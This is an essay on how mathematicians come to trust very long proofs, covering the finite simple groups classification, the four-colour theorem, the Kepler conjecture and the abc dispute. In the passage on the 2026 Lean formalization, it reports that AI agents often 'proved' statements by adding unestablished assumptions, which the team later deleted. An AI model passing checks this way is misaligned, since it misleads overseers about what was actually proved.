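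MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* quotes Aschbacher writing in 2004 that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 were still open. Some authors were careful to state that their results assumed the classification. Kantor's *Some consequences of the classification of finite simple groups* (1985), for example, surveyed results "obtained by assuming" the theorem. Results stated this way were correct whether or not the classification was complete, but a later author who cites one can easily drop the condition.

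Some evidence suggested that the list was complete. Nobody had discovered a new sporadic group since 1975, and heavy use of the theorem had not led to a contradiction. However, specialists knew how easily they could miss a group. *The Classification*, on the mathematician Mark Ronan's website, includes a group theorist's story about the Rudvalis group, one of the 26 sporadic groups. Although the group exists, the theorist had reached a contradiction while studying it, and later met a colleague who had also "disproved" it using only a true assumption. The theorist worried that someone working on the classification might have ruled out another real group in the same way, without being convinced enough of its existence to look for the mistake.

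Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the quasithin case themselves in two volumes, published in 2004, that run to 1,221 pages. They found no group missing from the list. Aschbacher wrote that year that mathematicians had found other gaps over the previous two decades and had closed most of them quickly. They had missed at least one other case, for which Koichiro Harada and Solomon published a correction in 2008.

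### The second-generation proof

Gorenstein and Richard Lyons, who had both worked on the classification, set out to rewrite its proof even before Gorenstein's 1983 announcement. They planned a series of books that would contain the complete proof, apart from a short list of background results, and recruited Solomon in the spring of 1982. Solomon explains that the existing proof was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited articles that were never published. Aschbacher adds that the proof used some "well-known" results that had no published proof.

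Gorenstein died in August 1992. The first six volumes came out between 1994 and 2005, and the seventh in 2018. Solomon then expected twelve in all and hoped to finish by 2023. At the end of that year, ten volumes were in print and the project was still in progress.

In 2018 he thought the date depended most on the groups one size up from the quasithin ones. A special case of a theorem by Ramón Flores and Richard Foote would have helped there, but their proof uses the classification, so citing it would have been circular. The new proof cannot use any result from the past forty years that depends on the classification, even one that other mathematicians firmly accept.

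The new proof is also not fully independent of the old one. It relies on Aschbacher and Smith's volumes for the quasithin groups, so an error there would affect both proofs. Lyons and Solomon also worked on the original, so they may overlook some of the same errors.

The people who understand the original proof are getting old. Solomon has retired, and so has Aschbacher, who told the Caltech Heritage Project that he was still trying to prove part of the classification again in a different setting. If the experts died before anyone had written the proof out in full, a determined newcomer could in principle learn the subject from the papers, but could no longer ask which "well-known" results nobody ever wrote down, or which published statements specialists have stopped trusting. In the 1980s, the only way to find out about Mason's manuscript was to ask someone who knew. A young mathematician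 also has little to gain professionally from spending years on a theorem that everyone already accepts.

### The formal proof of 2026

Formalization offers another way to preserve the proof. In January 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing started using AI to formalize parts of the classification directly from the literature (*FormaTheoria*, 2026). By August it had formal proofs of four major theorems, including Feit and Thompson's, in about 994,000 lines of Lean. An earlier team of fifteen people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem alone. Even so, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reported on 3 September that one of the Tsinghua researchers thought a complete formalization was still a very long way off.

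Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification on 26 October. Mathematicians and engineers at the company had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result runs to 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that it follows the original proof, not the second-generation one. At first the agents often proved a statement only after adding an assumption that nobody had established. Lean accepted these proofs because each was valid for the statement with the assumption included, and the team had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them.

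The agents also found mistakes in the published papers. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing assumptions, but Axiom Math counted 34 more noteworthy problems. The most serious one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, sets out what "unbalanced" means:

1. For any finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements.
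2. Choose an involution t in G, which is an element that does something, but does nothing when applied twice.
3. Collect the elements of G that commute with t, meaning that the order in which one applies them and t makes no difference. They form a group C.
4. G is unbalanced if, for some choice of t, O(C) is not contained in O(G).

John Walter's 1986 proof assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups produces only simple groups from the same family. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes a counterexample found by AI agents. It starts with PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements built from matrices over a number system with 49 elements. The operation leads from this group to PSL₂(7), which has 168 elements and is not in Walter's family.

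The Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, but this proof of it had been wrong for forty years. Axiom Math consulted Lyons and Solomon, and a theory Solomon proposed in 1976 suggested another way to prove it. The agents proved a new theorem to complete that proof. The company's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that used the original methods and did not need the new theorem.

Aschbacher and Smith's volumes contained a mistake too. One lemma stated that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a group for which one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true. But later steps had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

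A formal proof does not depend on anyone's memory, so living specialists no longer need to vouch for it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is correct. Xena notes that the statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and that its author has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If the definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and impossible to prove. A working proof would not reveal an extra entry, because the list would still include every simple group. Comparing the definitions with independent constructions of the groups, such as those in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), could help.

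### Who knows the theorem

In *Big mathematics*, a study of the theorem's history, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) suggest that the classification may be the first mathematics done on the scale of big science. It therefore raises the problem that Hardwig found in the physics paper with 99 authors, where each contributor could follow some of the evidence but probably none could follow all of it.

Perhaps each contributor knew the theorem, partly from their own work and partly from colleagues' testimony. But in the early 1980s, the testimony about quasithin groups rested on Mason's unfinished manuscript, not a sound proof. The contributors were then in much the same position as newspaper readers in June 1993, before Wiles repaired his argument.

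Perhaps mathematicians knew the theorem as a group, although no individual did. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell apply social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge together, to the classification. They argue that any good account of the theorem's standing has to be social, because describing what each individual knows leaves something out. In *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, Habgood-Coote offers a theory of how a group can know more than its members. A group can know the answer to a question because its members know parts of it, provided that the whole answer is available for the group to act on. "What are the finite simple groups?" looks like a good example, since one specialist knows the answer for groups of odd order, another for the quasithin ones, and everybody can use the complete list.

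Some philosophers, called deflationists, object that a group knows something only if its members do. They could say that after 2004 the best-informed specialists knew the theorem through a mix of proof and testimony, so we need not count the group as a further knower. This is a fair reply if testimony can give knowledge in mathematics, and it avoids saying that the people who proved the theorem did not know it.

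Another difficulty is that in 1985 mathematicians had the whole list and constantly acted on it, but nobody had a proof for the quasithin part. Being able to act on an answer is therefore a poor sign that a group knows it. Habgood-Coote's theory can handle this, because it also requires members to know the parts. But then somebody has to know that the parts cover every case and fit together, and the specialists were wrong about this in 1980. It is also unclear whether, on this theory, a group still knows a theorem after the last person who understood part of its proof dies. If the printed text is enough, a group can know something that none of its living members understands. Otherwise, it can lose its knowledge of a theorem without anyone noticing.

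Both views seem to imply that nobody knew the theorem until Aschbacher and Smith closed the gap in 2004. But by the same reasoning, nobody knew it then either, because Walter's argument was still wrong, and so was a lemma in the volumes that closed the gap. If knowing a theorem requires a proof with no false steps, then no person or group knew the classification before October 2026.

That standard seems too strict. Group theorists could repair the later mistakes with methods they already had, although one repair initially relied on a new theorem. The quasithin gap, by contrast, took 1,221 new pages to fill. It seems more reasonable to say that a community knows a theorem once its members can fix whatever is wrong with the proof without major new work. By this standard, the classification has been known since about 2004. How much work counts as major is vague, but referees already make the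 same judgment when they decide which gaps an author may leave.

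## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture: proofs with computer calculations

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem with a computer calculation too long for anyone to check by hand. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries get different colours. Thomas specifies in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that each country must be in one piece, and that countries which meet only at a point may share a colour. The question dates from 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough for the counties of England.

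### How Appel and Haken's proof works

Their method grew out of a failed proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and took one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a country, coloured the rest with four colours, and tried to free a colour for the missing country. If it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, the argument runs as follows:

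1. Start at the red neighbour and follow every chain of adjoining red and green countries. If no chain reaches the green neighbour, swap red and green in all of these countries. The red neighbour turns green, which frees red.
2. If a chain does reach the green neighbour, it forms a closed loop with the missing country and separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Blue and yellow chains from the blue neighbour cannot cross the loop, so swapping blue and yellow along them frees blue.

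For a country with five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps at once. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood discovered that the swaps can interfere with each other and leave two adjoining countries with the same colour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), nobody managed to repair that case directly.

Appel and Haken compiled a long list of groups of countries, called configurations. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one configuration from the list, but could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

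To show that the list is unavoidable, Appel and Haken used a method called discharging. Each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, and the surrounding sea counts as a country, Euler's formula for maps makes the total charge 12. Appel and Haken then moved charge between countries according to 487 fixed rules. This doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and a long case analysis shows that this happens only near a configuration on the list. They and Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, also did much checking by hand, according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020).

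The computer handled the other half. For each of the 1,482 configurations in the final list, it went through the possible colourings of the surrounding ring of countries. In the simplest case, it had to check that each colouring either extends to the configuration or can be changed, by swaps like Kempe's, into one that does. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, counting those that differ only in the names of the colours as one.

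### Trusting the calculation

Appel and Haken wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the work were "rather dismayed" by its use of computers. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), the computer scientist Richard Lipton remembers that Haken spoke to a full room at Yale, but many people doubted that they could trust the proof. Some asked what would happen if a power surge made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered.

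A mathematician with enough time and training could, in principle, check every step of an ordinary proof. With the four-colour theorem, experts had to trust a calculation, just as the public did. A programming error was probably a greater danger than a power surge, because it would recur on every run, while a surge would be unlikely to cause the same mistake twice. Finding a programming error would take a separately written program or a careful reading of the code.

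Later proofs reduced this risk. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, though it still left two lemmas to the computer. In *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues released the programs and data for others to examine. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians accepted the new proof immediately, but Calude wrote in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (2001) that the problem still caused controversy.

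In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. It covered the calculation as well as the written argument, because Gonthier proved that the checking program was correct before relying on its results. People still had to trust Coq and the machine it ran on, but no longer a separate program.

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, published by a team of six in March 2026, gives another computer proof. It uses 8,202 configurations, far more than the 1997 proof, but provides a much faster way to colour a map. For n countries, the earlier method takes roughly n² steps and the new one roughly n log n. With a million countries, that is about a trillion steps against twenty million, ignoring constant factors. In passages labelled "Sketch of computer-assisted proof", the team reports what the computer found, much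 as other authors cite a lemma. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, does not doubt the theorem, but he still wants a proof without a computer and a simpler explanation of why the theorem is true.

### Tymoczko's argument that the proof brings experiment into mathematics

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof:

1. A proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check it.
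2. Nobody can go through Appel and Haken's calculation.
3. So the four-colour theorem has no proof in the traditional sense, and anyone who accepts it as a theorem is using the word "proof" in a new sense.

He added that the new sense allows experimental evidence, because a mathematician's belief in the theorem now depends partly on how a machine behaved. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his conclusion that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", meaning partly through experience.

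Few people would dispute that the 1976 calculation was too long to survey, but defenders of the traditional concept of proof deny that a proof has to be surveyable. They hold that a proof is a series of valid steps, whether or not anyone can read them all, and that the computer's output is strong evidence that such a series exists. In saying this, they concede that mathematicians' grounds for believing the theorem include the reliability of a machine, which was a large part of Tymoczko's point.

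The surveyability requirement is also a problem for some proofs written by people. Probably nobody has read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Tymoczko could reply that different people surveyed different parts of it. But a large enough team could also divide up Appel and Haken's calculation, since each step is simple. The obstacle is its length, and it is hard to see why length alone should turn a deduction into an experiment.

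Secco and Pereira (2017) discuss how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered this dispute, and argue that it can dissolve some of the supposed problems. If someone multiplies 59 by 509 and gets 30,131, we conclude that they miscalculated, not that the product is sometimes 30,131. An unexpected result in an experiment, however, may be a discovery. By this test, Appel and Haken's computer was performing a calculation.

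Whether a particular calculation went wrong is still an empirical question, but this is equally true of a long calculation with pencil and paper, so Tymoczko seems to have identified a feature of long proofs in general. The calculation also involved no random choices, unlike the Miller–Rabin test for primes, and a reader who repeats it doesn't have to trust Appel and Haken about anything.

### Burge on computers and other minds

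Tyler Burge answered Tymoczko in a 1998 paper, *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he extended his account of testimony to computer proofs and other minds. On that account, people may by default accept what others say, because intelligible statements normally come from a rational source.

This argument applies even if computers are not rational themselves. People design computers and write programs to reach correct results, so the output still derives from minds. Relying on a computer therefore resembles relying on another mathematician. Burge calls such aids "resources for reason".

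Burge also denied that seeing the output makes the reader's knowledge empirical. He thought perception can simply make a result available, as memory does. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes his description of such a process as one that "constitutes no element in a justification". If Burge is right, mathematicians can know the four-colour theorem a priori, and Tymoczko's conclusion does not follow.

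One difficulty for Burge's argument is that programs often contain bugs, so anyone who knows this has a reason to doubt a new program written for a single proof. In 1976, removing that doubt required empirical evidence about the particular program. Since then, independent programs and a formal proof have confirmed the result, so the argument works better for today's readers than for the first people who heard about the proof. The comparison with testimony holds in both cases, because a colleague's word is also more credible once others have checked it.

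### The Kepler conjecture and Hales's proof

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual stack of oranges or cannonballs. We can calculate how much that stack fills from a cube with balls of radius 1 centred at its corners and at the middle of each face. Balls touch along the diagonals of the faces, so each edge has length 2√2. The cube contains an eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball, which makes four balls. Dividing their total volume by the cube's gives π/√18, or about 74%.

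It is much harder to show that no arrangement is denser. Jeffrey Lagarias explains some of the reasons in his introduction to *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011). If we assign each point in space to the nearest ball, a ball with twelve others placed symmetrically around it can fill 75.5% of its region. That pattern cannot continue through all of space, so a proof has to show that there is always extra empty space near dense spots. László Fejes Tóth suggested in 1953 how to reduce the question to a finite number of balls, and later proposed using computers. But the reduced problem seemed to involve about 40 balls and 120 variables.

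Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. In outline, it has three stages:

1. Divide space into regions in a way that reduces the conjecture to a claim about one ball and its near neighbours.
2. Represent the arrangement of those neighbours as a graph, a network of points and lines. Any counterexample would produce a graph of a restricted kind, and a computer listed more than 5,000 candidates.
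3. For each graph, show by computer that no real arrangement of balls satisfies all the necessary conditions.

The last stage replaces complicated conditions with simpler ones. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose that x + x² is at most 3 and x is at least 2. Write y for x², and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y is at least 6, which contradicts the first condition. The computer does this with many more variables, using a standard method called linear programming.

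The proof also needs nearly a thousand inequalities that hold over whole ranges of values. Testing sample values would not prove them, so the programs use interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed upper and lower bounds. For example, suppose the claim is that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. A simple version of the method bounds the expression between −0.11 and 1.22, which still allows negative values. A version that also uses the function's rate of change gives bounds of 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the claim for the whole range. If the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part.

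### Twelve referees and a verdict of 99%

The *Annals of Mathematics* had reason to be careful. In 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, but the journal's reviewers found problems in it. He published a revised version elsewhere in 1993, and Hales published counterexamples to parts of it in 1994.

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, assigned Hales and Ferguson's proof to twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. Szpiro's *Proving the Proof* (2006) describes their work. They held seminars that ran for whole academic years. The code, inputs and outputs took up three gigabytes, so the referees could not inspect all of it. They tested whether results were consistent, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions behind the programs.

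In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was sound. They had found no errors, but they could not certify the whole proof. MacPherson wrote to Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy". He added that a clearer manuscript might have led to a definite answer. The submitted manuscript consisted of separate papers whose notation varied, and Hales and Ferguson had not wanted to spend another year rewriting it.

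This verdict might well have been enough for an ordinary paper, whose referee may skip steps that look routine. The panel seems to have held this proof to a higher standard, probably because of the conjecture's history and the amount of unread code.

The editors first planned to publish the proof with a note that parts of it had been impossible to check. In 2005 the *Annals* published an abridged version and put the unreviewed code on its website, according to *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009). The full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006. The *Annals* also adopted a policy that referees might not check the computer part of a proof "line-by-line", but would examine how the authors had guarded against errors.

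Appel and Haken's proof had forced mathematicians to rely on a computer calculation. With Hales's proof, expert refereeing reached a limit. A leading journal gave twelve specialists years to check it, and they still could not give the verdict the editors wanted. American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing* reports Robert Connelly of Cornell University's suggestion that checking such a proof might have to be more like repeating an experiment than reading line by line.

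### Flyspeck

Hales said he chose formalization partly "in an effort to bypass the referees". He announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003 and expected it to take about 20 person-years. It finished in August 2014, and Hales (2024) also puts the total at about 20 years of work in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi wrote roughly half a million lines of code, mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light.

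| Part of the proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | based on a 300-page text | about 5 hours |
| List of possible graphs | 18,762 graphs | a few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 programs | about 15 hours |
| Inequalities | more than 23,000 pieces | about 5,000 processor-hours |

A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated the check of the inequalities in October 2014 and got identical results.

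The conjecture was true, so the referees' confidence in it was justified. But early work on the formalization exposed a gap in the published proof, which Hales and five colleagues filled in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The project also corrected hundreds of small errors, including a bug in the original program for listing graphs. The bug did not affect the 1998 proof, but it made an early draft of the revised proof miss two graphs.

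Flyspeck verified a heavily revised proof that divided space differently and used a different set of inequalities. Hales and colleagues therefore do not claim that the 1998 proof is free of errors. They thought the weakest point was a single statement translated by hand between HOL Light and Isabelle, the proof assistant that checked the list of graphs. People still had to compare the two versions and confirm that the final statement expressed what Kepler meant.

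### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on proof as a social process

Long before Flyspeck, three computer scientists had argued that machine verification could never do the work of mathematical readers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, were mainly attacking plans to prove software correct, but their argument rests on a view of how mathematicians come to believe theorems:

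1. A proof earns belief through a social process. Mathematicians explain it to colleagues, referee it, restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it.
2. A machine verification is too long and tedious for anyone to read, so it cannot go through this process.
3. So people can accept a verification only on blind faith, or not at all.

They described a proof as a message. A mathematician with a new proof runs into the hall to find someone to listen, but nobody would do that with thousands of lines of formal logic. The author thinks again if friends are unconvinced, and readers who are convinced produce their own versions. Carl Friedrich Gauss, for example, found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, and others brought the total to more than fifty.

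In another of their examples, an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results in topology. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered its result only after a third group supported the American one. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis took this as evidence that a proof on its own does little to raise confidence. The case also shows that readers may be slow to find an error in a long calculation, even when they know that one of two proofs must be wrong.

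### Replies to the social-process argument

Critics answered the paper within months. In a letter to the editor, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing in a naive version of it. W. D. Maurer compared verifiers with compilers, the programs that turn readable code into instructions for a machine. Programmers trust a compiler's output without reading it because the compiler has proved reliable.

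Maurer's comparison suggests that accepting a computer-checked proof need not be blind faith, because a proof assistant can go through the social process even if its individual proofs do not. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long, so experts can read and criticize it, and they have used it on many theorems. Mark Adams also checked the main part of Flyspeck by replaying it in HOL Zero, a separate system. People who accept the result rely on this record, much as they would rely on a careful referee's record.

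Asperti and colleagues also argue that a formal proof can cite earlier theorems, as an ordinary proof does, instead of spelling everything out from the axioms each time. They argue too that formal verification can support collaboration. In Flyspeck, for example, anyone could contribute a proof of one lemma without the others having to check it by hand.

Formal proofs have also been reused, although De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought verifications would not be. Gonthier developed proof techniques for the four-colour theorem and used them again for the Feit–Thompson theorem. Alexey Solovyev then adapted them for Flyspeck. An inequality from the Kepler proof has since helped settle two other open problems in geometry.

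The three authors were also too pessimistic about software. They predicted that no verifier would ever report "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but researchers have since verified a compiler and the core of an operating system. They were partly right about the demand for verification, however. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of the field, wrote in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research had set out to solve (quoted in *Communications of the ACM*). Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that a colleague of the editor Harry Lewis wanted to leave the 1979 paper out of a collection of classics because of its "polemical overreach".

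Their argument is stronger if it is about understanding. The algebraic geometer Pierre Deligne, whom Szpiro quotes, said, "I believe in a proof if I understand it." Flyspeck could not give him that understanding, because a successful check does not explain why the orange stack is the densest. Hales had to rethink much of the mathematics to formalize it, and he published the result as a book for human readers. But that explanation came from him and his colleagues, and the proof assistant would have accepted a correct proof without it.

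## The abc conjecture: when experts disagree about a proof

The abc conjecture is about how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. Let a and b be positive whole numbers with no common factor, and let c be their sum. Let d be the product of all the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. But 5 + 27 = 32 has the same primes, so d is again 30, which is smaller than c.

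The conjecture limits how often c can be much larger than d. As O'Neil (2012) states it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, for every ε > 0 only finitely many triples have c greater than d to the power 1 + ε. Without the ε the claim would be false, because infinitely many triples have c greater than d. If a = 1 and c = 9ⁿ, then b = 9ⁿ − 1 is a multiple of 8, so its different primes multiply to at most b/4. The only other prime is 3, so d is at most 3b/4, which is less than c for every n. A more extreme triple is 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, where d is 15,042 and c is 6,436,343, or about d to the power 1.63.

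Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the conjecture in 1985, and a proof would settle many other questions. Suppose, for example, that c were always less than d². If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, then d, the product of the different primes dividing these three powers, is at most abc, which is less than c³. So cⁿ would be less than c⁶, which is impossible when n is 6 or more. Fermat's Last Theorem would then need separate proofs only for exponents 3, 4 and 5, which mathematicians had by 1825.

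### Four papers that few people read

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) at Kyoto University, released four papers that he said proved the conjecture. They fill 719 pages in print and depend on his earlier work. A plan in his *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) lists 17 papers from 1995 to 2015 as background. He named the theory inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and invented much of its vocabulary. For example, the abstract of *Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory III* introduces a "log-theta-lattice" made of "Hodge theaters", described as "miniature models of conventional scheme theory".

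The proof aims to bound a number h that measures the size of an elliptic curve. A triple a + b = c gives such a curve, much as a solution of Fermat's equation gives the Frey curve, and the conjecture follows from a good enough upper bound on h. If one could show that Nh is at most h + C, for some N of 2 or more and some small C, then h would be at most C/(N − 1), which is the kind of bound the proof needs.

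To derive the inequality, Mochizuki takes two copies of the same number system and links them so that, roughly, a number in one corresponds to its Nth power in the other. The link respects multiplication but not addition. With N = 2, the squares of 2 and 3 multiply to 36, which is the square of 6, but they add to 13, which is not the square of 5. Using only what the two copies share, he then tries to rebuild enough of the lost structure to measure the same object in two ways. Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes this procedure, which allows for some ambiguity in the result. Corollary 3.12 deduces the inequality from this theorem.

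Nearly everything in these papers was new, so readers could not save time by skimming the standard parts. Many experts could not tell which steps mattered or what they would have to check, according to the interim report of Project LANA (2026), a group trying to verify the theory in Lean. O'Neil argued that this was Mochizuki's problem, because someone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians. Mochizuki describes a vicious circle in which people will not study the papers until they are confident that the theory is right, and cannot become confident without studying them.

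Workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford from 2015 onwards changed little. In December 2017 the number theorist Brian Conrad wrote that nobody outside "Mochizuki's orbit" would vouch for the proof, even off the record. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago added that mathematicians hesitated to call it wrong because they could not point to a definite error. Slashdot's *Titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture*, which reproduces Quanta Magazine's reporting, quotes both.

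### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof and that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

Scholze and Stix object to the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Each copy of the number system has its own copy of the real numbers as a measuring scale, and comparing measurements requires specifying how the scales correspond. Scholze and Stix drew these correspondences as a closed loop and found that the two routes around it give different results. One route leaves a number unchanged, while the other multiplies it by the average of 1², 2², 3², ..., m², where m is (l − 1)/2 and l is a prime that the construction fixes in advance.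 This average is l(l + 1)/12, or about 858 when l is 101. Allowing for a discrepancy that large would make the final inequality too weak to prove anything like the abc conjecture.

Mochizuki agrees that the loop does not close, but answers that Scholze and Stix created the problem by treating objects as identical when the theory has to keep them distinct. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix* (2018), he also complained that they raised vague doubts without proving their negative claims. His later reports develop the same answer. *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021) calls his critics the "redundant copies school" because they think the separate copies are unnecessary.

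Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong. He says Mochizuki's argument needs many different versions of an arithmetic structure. His *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) holds that Mochizuki never clearly proved that these versions exist, and that Scholze and Stix noticed this but wrongly inferred that they cannot exist. Joshi had already offered his own proof of Corollary 3.12 in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024). Mochizuki dismissed Joshi's papers in a March 2024 report, and Scholze did not accept them as a proof either.

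Nobody has polled specialists on the question. In 2018 Ivan Fesenko, a prominent supporter then at the University of Nottingham, told Quanta that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. There are also few publicly named critics who have worked through the disputed step. Most other number theorists seem to think these papers do not prove the conjecture, but largely because they trust Scholze and Stix. Joshi thinks that trust is misplaced, but acknowledges in an earlier report on the controversy that their conclusion was widely accepted.

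### Publication without acceptance

The papers passed peer review anyway. *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS) accepted them in 2020 and published them in a special issue in 2021. Mochizuki's institute runs the journal, and he was its editor-in-chief. The journal excluded him from the decision and had a special committee handle the papers. Two of his colleagues at the institute, Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, announced the acceptance.

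Journals normally exclude an editor from decisions about his own paper, and nothing suggests that the referees were careless or dishonest. But the committee's members worked with him or knew him, and outsiders could not read the referees' reports. Readers normally take a journal's word because they have no particular reason to doubt the paper. In this case, two respected experts had identified the exact step they thought was wrong, and critics found the same problem in the published version. Answering that objection requires an argument that convinces the objectors or other people able to judge it, not just an anonymous report that the proof is correct.

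Conversely, mathematicians can accept a proof that no journal has published. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 but never submitted them to a journal. Several teams worked through the preprints and wrote out the missing details, and by 2006 mathematicians had accepted the result.

Supporters of Mochizuki's theory treat it as established, and a few people have built on his result. For example, *Explicit Estimates in Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, by Mochizuki, Fesenko and three colleagues, gives a version of the main inequality with explicit constants. The physicist and blogger Peter Woit, in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, calls these supporters "a small circle of die-hards" in Kyoto and Nottingham and writes that everyone else has moved on.

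### Attempts to formalize the disputed step

Project LANA tried to break the deadlock. Its five core members include Hoshi, who took part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side, and Johan Commelin, Kiran Kedlaya and Adam Topaz, who are not part of Mochizuki's group. Their leader, Fumiharu Kato, began preparations in 2023. They met for intensive workshops from February 2025 and kept getting stuck at the same place, which they called the "wall".

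According to LANA's members, Mochizuki measures one object in two ways. The direct measurement uses the object's own number system. The indirect one uses the procedure of Theorem 3.11 and depends on a choice of auxiliary data, S. The proof needs at least one choice of S for which the two measurements agree. LANA's members believe the abc conjecture would follow from this, but they have no proof of it. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) adds that the original papers do not clearly explain why the two measurements are "tautologically equivalent", as Mochizuki maintains.

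The group disagrees with part of the 2018 criticism. They accept that Scholze and Stix's loop fails to close, but they think Mochizuki compares two measurements on one side of the link, so his argument does not have to go round the loop. They describe the missing agreement as "not manifestly false". As of July 2026, they had not decided whether the papers contain a real gap or they had failed to understand something. Many members, but not all, thought the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalize.

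Mochizuki has started his own Lean project. He thinks the theory's logic is simple and values Lean mainly as a way of communicating it. His plan has five stages. The first is the disputed step, and in April 2026 his group was early in that stage. He wrote that their code already recorded the logic of the theory's last part "in a nonnegatable fashion". LANA's members welcomed the code but noted that it still contained many "black boxes", parts that it assumes instead of constructing.

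### Goldman's novice and two experts

Hardwig's advice to defer to the experts does not help an outsider here, because the experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge their reasons directly. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments as they appear to her, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

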